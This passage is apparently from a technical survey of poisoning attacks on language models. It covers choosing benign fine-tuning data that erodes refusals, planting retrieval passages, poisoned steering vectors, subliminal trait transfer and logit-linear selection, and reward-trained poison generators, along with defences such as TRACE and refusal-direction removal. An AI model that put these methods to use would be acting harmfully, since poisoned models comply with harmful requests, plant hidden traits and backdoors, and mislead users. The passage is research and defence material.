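He and colleagues took the examples from Alpaca, a similar dataset called Dolly, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They first removed anything openly harmful from Alpaca and Dolly. They gave each fine-tuned model 520 harmful requests and had another model score the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5, averaged over several runs. Before fine-tuning, this share was 0%.

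| How the 100 examples were chosen | Alpaca | Dolly | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 13.0% | 8.2% | 41.0% |
| Most similar by representation | 71.0% | 31.8% | 18.3% |
| Most similar by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% | 53.4% |
| Least similar by gradient | 3.8% | 17.5% | 19.4% |

On Alpaca, both methods did about as well as fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples (65.8%). On Dolly, representation matching did clearly worse than the gradient method, although the gradient results varied widely between runs. On GSM8K, representation matching ranked the examples in reverse. The 100 problems it rated most similar to harmful examples did less damage than a random selection, while the 100 it rated least similar gave 47.3%.

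The format of the answers explains part of this. All of representation matching's top choices from Alpaca were lists or bullet points. When He and colleagues took random Alpaca examples and rewrote the answers as lists, harmful compliance rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. Randomly chosen mathematics examples from Alpaca gave 56.3%. They suggest that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, so an example that begins with a list number teaches the model to start with something other than a refusal. Representation matching may have done well on Alpaca because it found lists. In GSM8K every example is a mathematics problem, so format is much less useful for choosing among them.

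### Why similar examples can have opposite effects

He and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the fact that a representation does not describe how training on an example will change the model. A small model makes this concrete. It predicts a number by multiplying a fixed representation h by weights w. Its error on an example is e = w · h − y, where y is the correct value, and its loss is ½e². The gradient with respect to w is then eh. If a second example has representation h′ and error e′, one training step on the first example changes the loss on the second by about

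−η e e′ (h · h′),

where η is the learning rate. Comparing representations reveals only the last factor.

Suppose the two representations are those of "doctor" and "nurse", so that h · h′ = 0.74 and the cosine is 0.99. If both predictions are too low by 1, the change is −0.74η, and training on the first example improves the second prediction. If the first prediction is too high by 1 and the second too low by 1, the change is +0.74η, and training on the first example makes the second prediction worse. If the model already predicts the first example perfectly, training on it has no effect. The similarity is the same in all three cases. In a language model, the errors are the differences between the predicted probabilities and the tokens that come next, and the representations also change during fine-tuning.

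Gradients contain the errors, so they should predict the effect of training better than representations. But He and colleagues' comparison is less favourable to gradients than it appears in the table, because only the gradient score subtracted the similarity to refusals. Without that subtraction, the top-ranked examples gave 46.6% on Alpaca and 4.9% on Dolly, both well below representation matching. The lowest-ranked Dolly examples gave 47.9%, so this ranking was also reversed. The contrast with refusals may therefore have mattered as much as the choice between gradients and representations, and representation matching might have improved with the same contrast.

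The selected examples also worked on models that were not used to select them. The 100 Alpaca examples selected by representation matching with Llama 2 7B raised harmful compliance to 57.0% in Llama 3 8B, compared with 25.9% for random examples, and to 49.3% in Google's Gemma 7B, compared with 34.2%. An attacker could therefore select examples with a proxy model. All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and the percentages may not apply to current ones.

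Developers can use the same ranking to avoid damage. Fine-tuning on the 100 GSM8K problems with the lowest gradient scores gave nearly the same accuracy in mathematics as fine-tuning on the top 100 (19.2% against 21.0%), and the model complied with far fewer harmful requests.

### Planting passages in a search collection

Similarity is a more reliable guide when the target is a retrieval system, because no model is then trained on the planted text. An attacker with access to the system's embedding model can calculate in advance how close a planted passage will be to a given question.

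A poisoned passage can change an answer only if the system retrieves it and it then influences the language model's output. If the system retrieves the passage for 75% of the relevant questions, and the passage changes the answer in half of those cases, the attack works on 37.5% of the relevant questions. The two requirements can conflict. A passage that only repeated the user's question would be close to it in embedding space, but would not lead the model to a different answer.

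The attacker rarely knows the exact wording of future questions. A common solution is to collect sample questions on a topic, average their embeddings, and write a passage whose embedding is close to that average. Suppose two questions have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. Their average is (0.8, 0.4), and a passage whose embedding points in that direction has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with both. If the system retrieves ten passages, it will retrieve this one as long as fewer than ten others are closer to the question. Topics on which people ask very different questions are harder to attack, because the average is further from each question.

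Searching for text with the right embedding is hard because it means choosing whole tokens, which also hampers gradient attacks on training data. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, compared 14 search methods on this task, giving each the same amount of computing. For each of eight topics, they took a passage with malicious content and used each method to search for a short string that, when appended, would move the passage's embedding closer to the average embedding of half the sample questions. They kept the other half for testing, and repeated the comparison on four open embedding models.

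Three methods that use gradients to shortlist tokens ranked highest, with average ranks of 2.3, 2.5 and 3.1 out of 14. The differences between them are not statistically significant. The methods ranked in almost the same order in a parallel test, where they searched for text that makes chatbots comply with harmful requests (a correlation of 0.94). Advances in jailbreaking, a much more active field, may therefore also strengthen attacks on retrieval. Methods that brought passages closer to the average also got them into the top ten more often for new questions (a correlation of 0.95). Similarity therefore predicted success well in this setting, unlike on GSM8K.

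In a separate test, Ben-Tov and Sharif added ten malicious passages about Harry Potter to a collection of 8 million. They optimised strings in these passages on 61 questions and tested the passages on 62 others. At least one planted passage reached the top ten for 72% to 76% of the test questions, far more often than the same passages without the optimised strings. One of the two embedding models was OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, available only as an online service that returns embeddings but no gradients. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore used a random search that changes a few tokens at a time and keeps improvements.

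The test used 62 questions on a single topic, and its margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. Ben-Tov and Sharif measured only retrieval in this test, not whether a language model would repeat what the passages contained. Such searches often produce strings that look like gibberish, which a filter for unnatural text might catch, but an attacker can also use a reward to train a language model to write the passages.

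### Swaying the answer

Optimising the second requirement takes more computing, because the answer depends on everything else the model reads at the same time. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *FlashRT*, call this type of attack knowledge corruption. The attacker looks for a text T that maximises

P(target answer | instructions, other passages with T among them, question).

Each attempt requires running the language model on the whole input. For an input of 32,000 tokens, a standard search method needed 264 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than any ordinary graphics processor has. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 66 gigabytes by approximating parts of the calculation, and made the search two to seven times faster. Their method requires the language model's weights, and an outsider would also have to guess which other passages the system will retrieve.

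Attackers can often avoid this search. In PoisonedRAG, a widely studied attack, the attacker picks a question and a false answer, then has a language model write several documents that support the answer. Each document reads naturally, and their agreement makes the answer more convincing.

### Tracing an answer to its source

That agreement also gives defenders something to look for. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, developed a method called TRACE that checks the retrieved documents before the language model answers. It measures how strongly each token in a document affects the model's readiness to begin an answer. If xᵢ is the embedding of token i and y is a standard opening such as "Yes, the answer is:", the influence of the token is

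‖∇ log P(y | x)‖,

where the gradient is taken with respect to xᵢ. A large value means that a small change to this token's embedding would make the opening much more or less probable.

TRACE picks the most influential words in each document, leaving out punctuation, very common words and words from the question. It keeps those that recur in several documents. In a second round, it replaces the standard opening with each remaining word or phrase and measures influence again. If the same influential words still recur across documents, it raises an alarm. The recurring words often include the false answer, so the operator can see what the attacker wanted the model to say.

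Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on three sets of questions, with five poisoned documents per question and five documents retrieved. At a balanced setting, it detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions, averaged over three language models. It also identified at least part of the false answer in 81% of attacks. With a more sensitive setting, it generally detected more attacks than RAGForensics, a method that asks a language model to judge the documents. It took about 1.2 seconds per question on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 9 seconds for RAGForensics. RAGForensics also requires someone to first suspect that an answer is wrong.

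The false alarms are a serious problem when attacks are rare. If one question in 1,000 is under attack, TRACE would raise about 131 false alarms for each attack, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE as a first check, followed by a closer look at the documents it flags. TRACE can detect that several documents are pushing the model towards the same answer, but not whether that answer is false, so clean documents that agree with each other can also trigger false alarms. On 17 questions for which at least three clean documents supported the correct answer, the false alarm rate was 39%.

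The test conditions also suited the method, because poisoned documents could fill all five places. An attacker who plants a single document, or words the false answer differently in each one, might escape detection, though a single document is less likely to change the answer. Chen and colleagues tested only PoisonedRAG, so it is unclear how well TRACE would detect passages with optimised strings like Ben-Tov and Sharif's.

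### Poisoned examples for steering vectors

Some users control a language model by changing its hidden representations directly. They collect pairs of texts, one with a certain property and one without, such as requests with and without an instruction to answer in Spanish. They then compute

v = (average representation of texts with the property) − (average representation of texts without it).

Adding this steering vector v to the model's hidden representations while it processes a prompt makes the model more likely to answer in Spanish, without fine-tuning. People share such vectors online, along with the example sets used to make them.

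*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can poison these example sets. The attack leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it falls outside the usual definition of data poisoning, but the victim still relies on data that the attacker has altered. The attack also avoids the uncertainty of training, because a steering vector is a difference between two averages. An attacker with access to the model can calculate exactly what vector the poisoned texts will produce.

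The researchers tested four advertised behaviours (answering in Spanish, in French, in lower case or with bold text) on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. With the poisoned vectors, the models complied with 20% to 55% of harmful requests, 19 to 51 percentage points more than with clean vectors at the same strength. On harmless requests, the share of answers showing the advertised behaviour changed by at most 11 points and sometimes rose. A user who tried a poisoned Spanish vector on ordinary questions would get answers in Spanish and have no reason to suspect anything. In one of the eight tests, lower-case text on Gemma, even the clean vector produced the behaviour only 14% of the time, so a careful user would probably have rejected the vector anyway.

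Two obvious checks failed to detect the poisoning. Recomputing the vector from the published texts confirms only that it was calculated correctly, and the poison is in the texts themselves. A strong language model that screened the texts for harmful or suspicious content flagged only 17 of 960 poisoned texts.

A third defence worked much better. Earlier research had found that whether a model refuses depends largely on one direction in its hidden representations. A defender can estimate this direction from harmful and harmless prompts and remove it from an untrusted vector. If r is a vector of length 1 in the refusal direction, the cleaned vector is

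v − (v · r) r.

For example, if v is (1, 0.5) and r is (0, 1), the result is (1, 0). This defence eliminated, on average, about 82% of the extra harmful compliance and changed the advertised behaviour by no more than nine percentage points. Aidakhmetov and colleagues also considered a defence that rejects any vector that points too far towards compliance. When they repeated their most successful attack under such a limit, it kept at most 9% of its effect. Both defences protect only against attacks on refusal, and the experiments included no model with more than 8 billion parameters.

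## Choosing ordinary data for its hidden effect on a model

He and colleagues chose fine-tuning examples whose embeddings or gradients resembled those of harmful examples. An attacker can instead choose examples by how much a system prompt (the standing instruction a model receives before the user's message) changes the probabilities the model assigns to them. The chosen examples don't have to resemble the target behaviour in any way a reader would notice, because the trait is spread across the dataset and isn't visible in any single example.

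### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model in its system prompt that it loved owls, then had it continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They fine-tuned a student model on the remaining lists, starting from the same base model as the teacher. The student never received the system prompt, yet it became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Code and written-out reasoning could also carry traits, including misaligned behaviour.

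The effect can be large, but it depends on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher prompted to love cats. A student with the smallest possible LoRA adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

Transfer mostly failed when teacher and student had different base models. Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of reading-group slides, quotes a case in which data from GPT-4.1 nano passed traits to another copy of that model but not to Qwen2.5. Transfer probably fails because the filter removes everything a reader would connect with owls and leaves only the prompt's side effects on the choice of numbers. These side effects depend on the particular model's weights.

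Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found evidence for this. For ten traits, they measured how a system prompt shifted the hidden representations of two models, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 3. Adding a model's shift to the unprompted model made it better at predicting number sequences that the prompted model had generated. But adding OLMo's shift to OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

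Hidden traits can also pass between model families. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a million sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats, and Llama then named the cat in a few percent of answers, up from none in 1,000. A Qwen student trained on the same data did so in 57% to 80% of answers. Traits transfer between families more easily through ordinary prose. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports using normal-looking text to transfer positive sentiment about Ronald Reagan, the UK and other subjects.

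However, some of that prose may contain readable hints. In phantom transfer, a method by Draganov and colleagues, a teacher with a hidden preference answers everyday instructions, and a filter removes answers that refer to the preference. Feng and colleagues examined the published data from a teacher that preferred Catholicism and found that about one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When they regenerated the data with a different model as the filter, the effect fell by about half.

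### Log-linearity

Subliminal learning might have been a curiosity of number lists. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, proposed a general mechanism that also applies to data nobody generated for the purpose. Let P(r | p, s) be the probability that a model gives answer r to prompt p under system prompt s. Log-linearity is the hypothesis that

log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r),

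where φ turns the system prompt into a vector, and ψ turns the prompt and answer together into another vector of the same length. In practice the vectors would need about 10,000 entries.

A model's log-probabilities could be arranged in a table with a row for every possible system prompt and a column for every possible pair of prompt and answer. The table would be far too large to write down, but log-linearity means that one vector per row and one per column are enough to reproduce it approximately. In mathematical terms, the table has approximately low rank. A limited set of rows then determines all the others, since every other row is a weighted combination of them. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) explains this for the exact case.

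Let ∅ be the empty system prompt. The effect of s is then a direction, v = φ(s) − φ(∅), and subtracting one log-probability from the other gives

log P(r | p, s) − log P(r | p, ∅) ≈ v · ψ(p, r).

If s expresses a love of owls, the answer "I really love owls" to a question about animals has a large positive value. An answer about storing bread also has a value, probably tiny, which may be positive or negative.

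Shetty (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, a lecture by one of the paper's authors, connects this with training by assuming that fine-tuning barely moves the vectors ψ and mostly changes φ(∅), the model's default position. Training on examples (pᵢ, rᵢ) raises their total log-probability, which is approximately φ(∅) · Σψ(pᵢ, rᵢ), so the default position moves in the general direction of Σψ(pᵢ, rᵢ). If that sum has a positive component along v, the model starts to behave as though it had received the system prompt.

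Subliminal learning follows as a special case. The prompted teacher's answers are, on average, more probable with the system prompt than without it, even when they are only lists of numbers. Each list therefore moves the student a little along v during training.

### Scoring a preference pair

Logit-linear selection applies the same idea to an existing preference dataset. The attacker writes a system prompt s that describes the target behaviour and picks a teacher model to do the scoring. For each prompt p with a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻, the attacker calculates

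score = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p, ∅) − log P(r⁻ | p, ∅)].

The first bracket is the gap between the two answers with the system prompt, and the second is the gap without it. The score is therefore how much the system prompt widens the gap. The attacker divides the score by the length of the answers, discards pairs with negative scores and keeps the highest-scoring fraction of the rest. The victim trains on these pairs without any system prompt. Unlike an attack that flips preference labels, this one changes no texts or labels.

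Suppose a pair concerns how to keep bread fresh, and neither answer mentions an animal. With invented log-probabilities, the calculation might look like this.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | −40 | −43 | 3 |
| Owl system prompt | −41 | −45.5 | 4.5 |

The score is 4.5 − 3 = 1.5. If the two answers total 60 tokens, dividing by length gives 0.025. The system prompt made both answers less likely, but it reduced the probability of the rejected one more. In a second pair, the gap might be 8 without the system prompt and 7.5 with it. The teacher's preference for the chosen answer is much stronger in this pair, but the score is 7.5 − 8 = −0.5, so the attacker drops it.

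### How weak correlations add up

By log-linearity, the score of a pair is approximately v · d, where d = ψ(p, r⁺) − ψ(p, r⁻). Suppose every d has length 1, and each selected pair has a component of just 0.05 along v, with the rest in a random direction. The cosine similarity between one pair's d and v is then 0.05. The sum of 100 such d's has a component of 5 along v and about 10 in other directions, because the random parts largely cancel, so the cosine rises to 0.45. With 10,000 pairs, the components are 500 and about 100, and the cosine is 0.98. Without selection, pairs with −0.05 would offset those with +0.05, and the sum would have almost no component along v.

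The other directions cancel only if the pairs differ enough. If every d also had a component of 0.2 in one shared direction, such as towards helpful answers, the cosine could never exceed about 0.24, however many pairs the attacker added. Aden-Ali and colleagues therefore expect selection to work less well on supervised fine-tuning data, whose examples all point towards the behaviour the dataset is supposed to teach, than on preference pairs, which cover more varied directions.

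Real scores are consistent with many weak correlations of mixed sign. Feng and colleagues used a system prompt about loving owls to score four public preference datasets. They first removed items that mentioned owls from the Stack Exchange dataset, and the other three datasets hardly mentioned owls.

| Dataset | Pairs scored | Positive score | Pairs used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 1,550,000 | 48% | 37,209 |
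| SHP | 327,976 | 47% | 15,000 |
| HH-RLHF | 112,878 | 47% | 14,995 |
| OpenAssistant | 32,939 | 42% | 13,978 |

### The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation

The score closely matches what direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to do. DPO compares the model M with a reference model, normally the same model before this stage of training. The implicit reward of an answer is

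β log [P_M(r | p) / P_ref(r | p)],

where a larger β keeps M closer to the reference. Training increases the reward of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If m is the difference between the two rewards, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

Before training, M is identical to the reference model, so both pairs have a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69. Now suppose that M behaved exactly like the reference model with the system prompt s. If the teacher is also the reference model, m would be β times the score before division by length. With β set to 1 for simplicity, the loss would fall to 0.20 on the bread pair and rise to 0.97 on the second pair. Selection thus keeps the pairs on which adopting the trait reduces the victim's training loss the most.

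Developers can create such a dataset by accident. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3's preference data. In half of the main set, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters wrote every preferred answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote every rejected answer. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

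OLMo 3 wrongly gave in to a user's correction 12% of the time before preference training and 35% after training on these pairs. Training with the labels reversed lowered the rate to 0.6%. Only 11 examples in the full preference dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none of them showed the model giving in wrongly. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did, so the contrast between the two writers' answers caused much of the effect.

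### What the selected data taught

In the original experiments, which Shetty describes, OLMo 2 7B Instruct scored Tulu 2.5, a standard preference dataset for training helpful assistants. The team kept the highest-scoring tenth and tested three kinds of behaviour:

- For animal preferences, they removed every example that mentioned the animal, and counted how often the trained model brought it up in 1,000 answers to general questions.
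- For a change of language, they kept only English examples, and counted answers in the target language.
- For misalignment, the system prompt described a tyrant, and another model judged the answers.

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that models trained on the selected subsets showed all three kinds of behaviour, including answering in a language absent from the training data. When asked about household budgets, a model trained to favour elephants compared large unexpected bills to an elephant in the bushes. The subsets also affected models with other architectures.

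Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, confirmed the transfer with a smaller teacher. They used OLMo 2 1B to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs from Tulu 2.5 to induce either sycophancy or misalignment. They then trained the teacher itself and four unrelated models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on the selected pairs. This increased the target trait compared with both the untrained models and models trained on random pairs. An attacker can therefore select data with a small open model without knowing which model the victim will train.

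Selection does not work on every dataset. Blank, Ying and colleagues used it to pick 25,000 sycophancy-inducing pairs from the OLMo 3 data written by two Qwen models, but the resulting models were less than 3% more sycophantic than those trained on random pairs. With OLMo 3's normal training settings, there was no difference. The method did work for them on Tulu 2.5. They think the OLMo 3 pairs all carry a little of the same signal, so training on a random subset has about the same effect as training on a selected one.

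The attacker also needs a lot of control over the training data. In these experiments, the selected pairs, usually 14,000 or more, made up the entire preference dataset. Someone who publishes a "cleaned" version of a public dataset could control all of its contents, but a commenter or crowd worker could not. Mixing in clean data would probably weaken the effect. It did in phantom transfer, where Feng and colleagues replaced some of the poisoned answers with clean ones and found no effect when the poisoned share was smallest. They kept the total size fixed, so their test does not show whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned examples or their proportion.

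### Where the explanation is only approximate

The attacker computes the scores from the teacher's probabilities, so the method would run even if log-linearity were false. Log-linearity helps explain why training on the highest-scoring examples changes behaviour on unrelated prompts.

The evidence for the low-rank structure is fairly good but indirect. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025), Golowich, Liu and Shetty measured samples of the table, since nobody can compute all of it. The approximation error fell as a power of the vector length, with about the same exponent for samples of different sizes, and they extrapolate from this to the full table. The structure is absent from untrained models and develops during pretraining, so it is an observed regularity and not a mathematical consequence of the network's design. Even a small average error may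 matter here, because each score is a small difference between large log-probabilities.

Aden-Ali and colleagues also proved that if log-linearity holds and the teacher is close to the reference model, a model that nearly minimises the DPO loss on the selected pairs changes in a way that correlates with the effect of the system prompt. The correlation may fall well short of full imitation. The theorem does not cover an unrelated student, and transfer to one depends on the further assumption that different models share roughly the same vectors ψ.

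That assumption is hard to reconcile with subliminal learning. If all models shared ψ for every text, number lists should transmit traits from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5 about as well as ordinary answers do. They mostly do not, so ψ is probably more similar across models for meaningful prose than for arbitrary numbers, and log-linearity alone does not predict which data will transfer.

### Rank, steering and prompting

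In follow-up work in 2026, researchers disagreed about when hidden traits transfer, including the role of LoRA's rank, the number of independent directions in which training can change each weight matrix. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and concluded that it would not occur without LoRA. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning.

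Feng and colleagues traced the pattern to the use of one learning rate for every rank. Once they tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. With 500,000 distinct number sequences, models at every rank they tested acquired the trait, as did a fully fine-tuned model. Repeating 10,000 sequences 40 times did not have the same effect. These results agree with *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), where students of a vision-language model trained on 100,000 sequences showed only slightly less of the trait at rank 256 than at rank 8. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as recovering a vector from noisy observations, where an error almost undetectable in a single gradient can dominate the final result.

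For logit-linear selection, Feng and colleagues found that low-rank LoRA also transferred the owl preference more strongly than full fine-tuning, wherever it transferred at all. Raising β fourfold strengthened the effect, even though a higher β keeps the model closer to the original and so might seem safer. Raising it sixteenfold lost some or all of the gain. Feng and colleagues suggest that such restrictions favour simple changes to the model, and that a general liking for owls is simpler than memorising thousands of separate answers.

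Work on steering supports the idea that a trait can be a single direction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues calculated a steering vector for the teacher's system prompt, and students trained on the teacher's numbers developed a similar shift in their inner layers. A single shift did not explain the whole effect, but undoing it in the student removed more than half of the trait, and removing it from the teacher while it generated the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. The shift resembles the direction v in log-linearity, except that v describes output probabilities.

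Hu, Koyejo and Potts started from the system prompt instead. They proved that, with unlimited unfiltered data from a prompted teacher, no other system prompt fits the data better than the original. In experiments, they could recover the teacher's trait from number lists even when students trained on those lists did not acquire it. Llama models showed almost no subliminal learning under the usual procedure, but showed it when the researchers added tokens to the system prompt or trained only the token embeddings. A dataset that leaves one model unchanged may therefore affect another, or the same model trained differently.

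### Adding a trait or amplifying one

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), Syla and Li's notes on Shetty's lecture, describes subliminal effects as drawing out or amplifying tendencies the model already has. This is largely built into logit-linear selection, because the score depends on how the teacher responds to a system prompt, so the teacher must already be able to produce the behaviour when told to. Training then makes the behaviour a default that no longer needs an instruction.

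The steering results seemed to support the same conclusion. Across 16 animals, students learned a preference more readily if adding the corresponding shift to the untrained model already produced that preference. In Qwen2.5, steering could not induce a preference for four of the animals, and students did not learn to prefer them. But Feng and colleagues later transferred strong preferences for two of the four, rabbits and frogs, to the same model by using rank 1 and a tuned learning rate, so failure under one procedure is poor evidence that a model lacks the trait.

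Other experiments show that data from a teacher can pass on more than latent preferences. Following work by Dubiński and colleagues, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to count letters, which raised its accuracy from 10% to 93%. Students trained only on its answers to ordinary instructions counted letters better than students trained on the original model's answers. In a second test, the teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Students trained to match its next-token probabilities on number lists acquired the same backdoor, though the model never answered these questions in French before this training. The model could already write French and recognise names, so it learned only the link between them.

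The clearest example of a new ability comes from a small network that starts from random weights. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match some of the teacher's outputs, other than its digit predictions, on images of pure noise. The student learned to classify digits without having seen any. In all three cases, a specially trained teacher generated the training signal. Logit-linear selection has no such teacher and can only choose among existing answers. The traits researchers have planted with it (fondness for an animal, another language, sycophancy, a malicious persona) are all ones that a system prompt can produce.

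## Training a generator of poison with a reward

An attacker can train a language model to write new poison texts instead of selecting existing ones. The training uses an attack reward, a number that measures how well each text worked. Instead of searching for a single good text, the attacker adjusts a probability distribution over all possible texts so that effective ones become more likely.

Training can change a generator's probabilities by small amounts, even though words themselves are discrete. For example, a generator that writes "nurse" 60% of the time and "gravel" 40% of the time can move to 59% and 41%. Its output is always real words, so the attacker doesn't have to round embedding vectors to the nearest words.

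Training a data generator with a reward predates its use for poisoning. *Learning To Simulate* (2018) trained a program to choose the settings of a simulator that produced training data. The reward for each choice was the accuracy of a model trained on the simulated data. An attacker can instead use the success of the attack as the reward.

### The objective and its gradient

Let π(x) be the probability that the generator writes text x, π₀(x) the same probability for the language model it started from, and R(x) the attack reward. The attacker maximises

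J = E[R(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

E is the average over texts that the generator writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the same texts. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the generator moves away from its starting point. β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Since π₀ is an ordinary language model, the penalty discourages text that no one would naturally write.

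The average reward is Σ π(x)R(x), where only π depends on the generator's parameters. Because ∇π = π ∇log π, its gradient is

∇E[R(x)] = Σ R(x) ∇π(x) = E[R(x) ∇log π(x)].

This is the score-function gradient. The factor ∇log π(x) is the direction in which to change the generator's parameters to make x more likely, and the attacker can compute it from the generator alone. To estimate the gradient, the attacker samples a batch of texts from the generator, measures each text's reward, multiplies each text's direction by that reward, and averages the results. To include the penalty, the attacker replaces R(x) with R(x) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x)).

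The formula contains the value of R but not its derivative, so neither the victim model nor its training has to be differentiable. The generator can be trained even if the system reveals only whether an attack succeeded.

The drawback is that the gradient estimate is noisy. Suppose the generator writes three texts equally often and their rewards are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. Because all three rewards are positive, even the worst text becomes more likely whenever it appears in a batch, and the better texts become more likely than the worst only over many batches. Subtracting the average reward of 0.4 changes the rewards to −0.3, 0 and 0.3. The expected gradient stays the same, because the probabilities always add up to one, but the worst text now becomes less likely as soon as it appears in a batch. *Learning To Simulate* subtracted a running average of earlier rewards to reduce this noise.

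### The best distribution

The best possible generator has a simple formula, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the derivation adds that condition to J with a multiplier λ. Setting the derivative with respect to π(x) to zero gives

R(x) − β(log(π(x)/π₀(x)) + 1) + λ = 0,

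and solving for π(x) gives

π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(R(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the total equal to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats π₀ as a prior belief about which texts are good and the exponential as the evidence that updates it. A second proof, in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), rewrites the objective as

J = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on the generator, so J is highest when π equals π\*.

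For the three texts above, with β = 0.2, the exponentials are 1.65, 7.39 and 33.1. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.04, 0.18 and 0.79, and the mean reward rises from 0.40 to 0.62. A generator that always wrote the third text would receive a reward of 0.70 and a penalty of 0.22, leaving 0.48. The best distribution has a penalty of only 0.10, leaving 0.53. The table shows how the result depends on β.

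| β | Text with reward 0.1 | Text with reward 0.4 | Text with reward 0.7 | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 0.05 | under 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.70 |

The formula also explains why these attacks tend to produce readable text. If gibberish is a million times less likely than a normal sentence under π₀, its reward must be higher by β × ln(1,000,000) for the trained generator to produce both equally often. With β = 0.2, that difference is about 2.8, which is impossible if rewards run from 0 to 1.

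### Group relative policy optimisation

Many researchers now train generators with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a version of the score-function method. For each prompt, such as a question the attacker wants a system to answer wrongly, the generator writes a group of K texts. The advantage of text k is

Aₖ = (rₖ − r̄) / s,

where rₖ is its reward, r̄ the group's average and s the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The update makes texts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

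GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the generator. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated generator divided by its probability when the generator wrote the text. For each token, the attacker maximises

min(ρAₖ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₖ),

usually with a KL penalty as before. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, making a token in a good text more than 1.2 times as likely brings no further gain, so a few lucky samples can't change the generator too much.

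Dividing by the standard deviation discards the overall size of the differences between rewards. Rewards of 0.39, 0.40 and 0.41 give the same advantages as 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, so the generator may learn as strongly from noise as from a real difference. When all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero.

### Poison for retrieval systems

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, used GRPO to train a generator of poison for retrieval systems. They give two reasons why earlier attacks work less well in practice than in tests. Retrieval systems cut documents into chunks before storing them, which can split a planted passage in two, and users rarely word a question exactly as the attacker expected. In their setting, the attacker doesn't know which models the target system uses and can't send it questions, so the reward comes from proxy models. It adds up four parts, scaled to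 similar ranges:

- The retrieval part combines the words that the text shares with the question and the cosine similarity of their embeddings, averaged over three embedding models.
- The generation part is 1 if a small language model produces the attacker's answer after receiving the question and the planted text, and 0 otherwise.
- The robustness part repeats these measurements on paraphrases of the question.
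- The fluency part is the text's perplexity with a minus sign.

To prepare for chunking, they cut each text at a random point and used the higher of the two pieces' rewards. Word counts, random cuts and yes-or-no tests have no useful derivatives, but the score-function gradient doesn't need them.

Confundo's trained generator has only 0.6 billion parameters. On questions about Harry Potter, one planted text per question made a system running Llama 3 8B give the attacker's answer 88% of the time. AuthChain, the best of four earlier attacks, succeeded 54% of the time. Confundo's texts averaged 31 words, compared with 115 for AuthChain's. When users paraphrased the questions, Confundo's success rate fell by 7%, while those of the earlier attacks fell by 40% to 50%.

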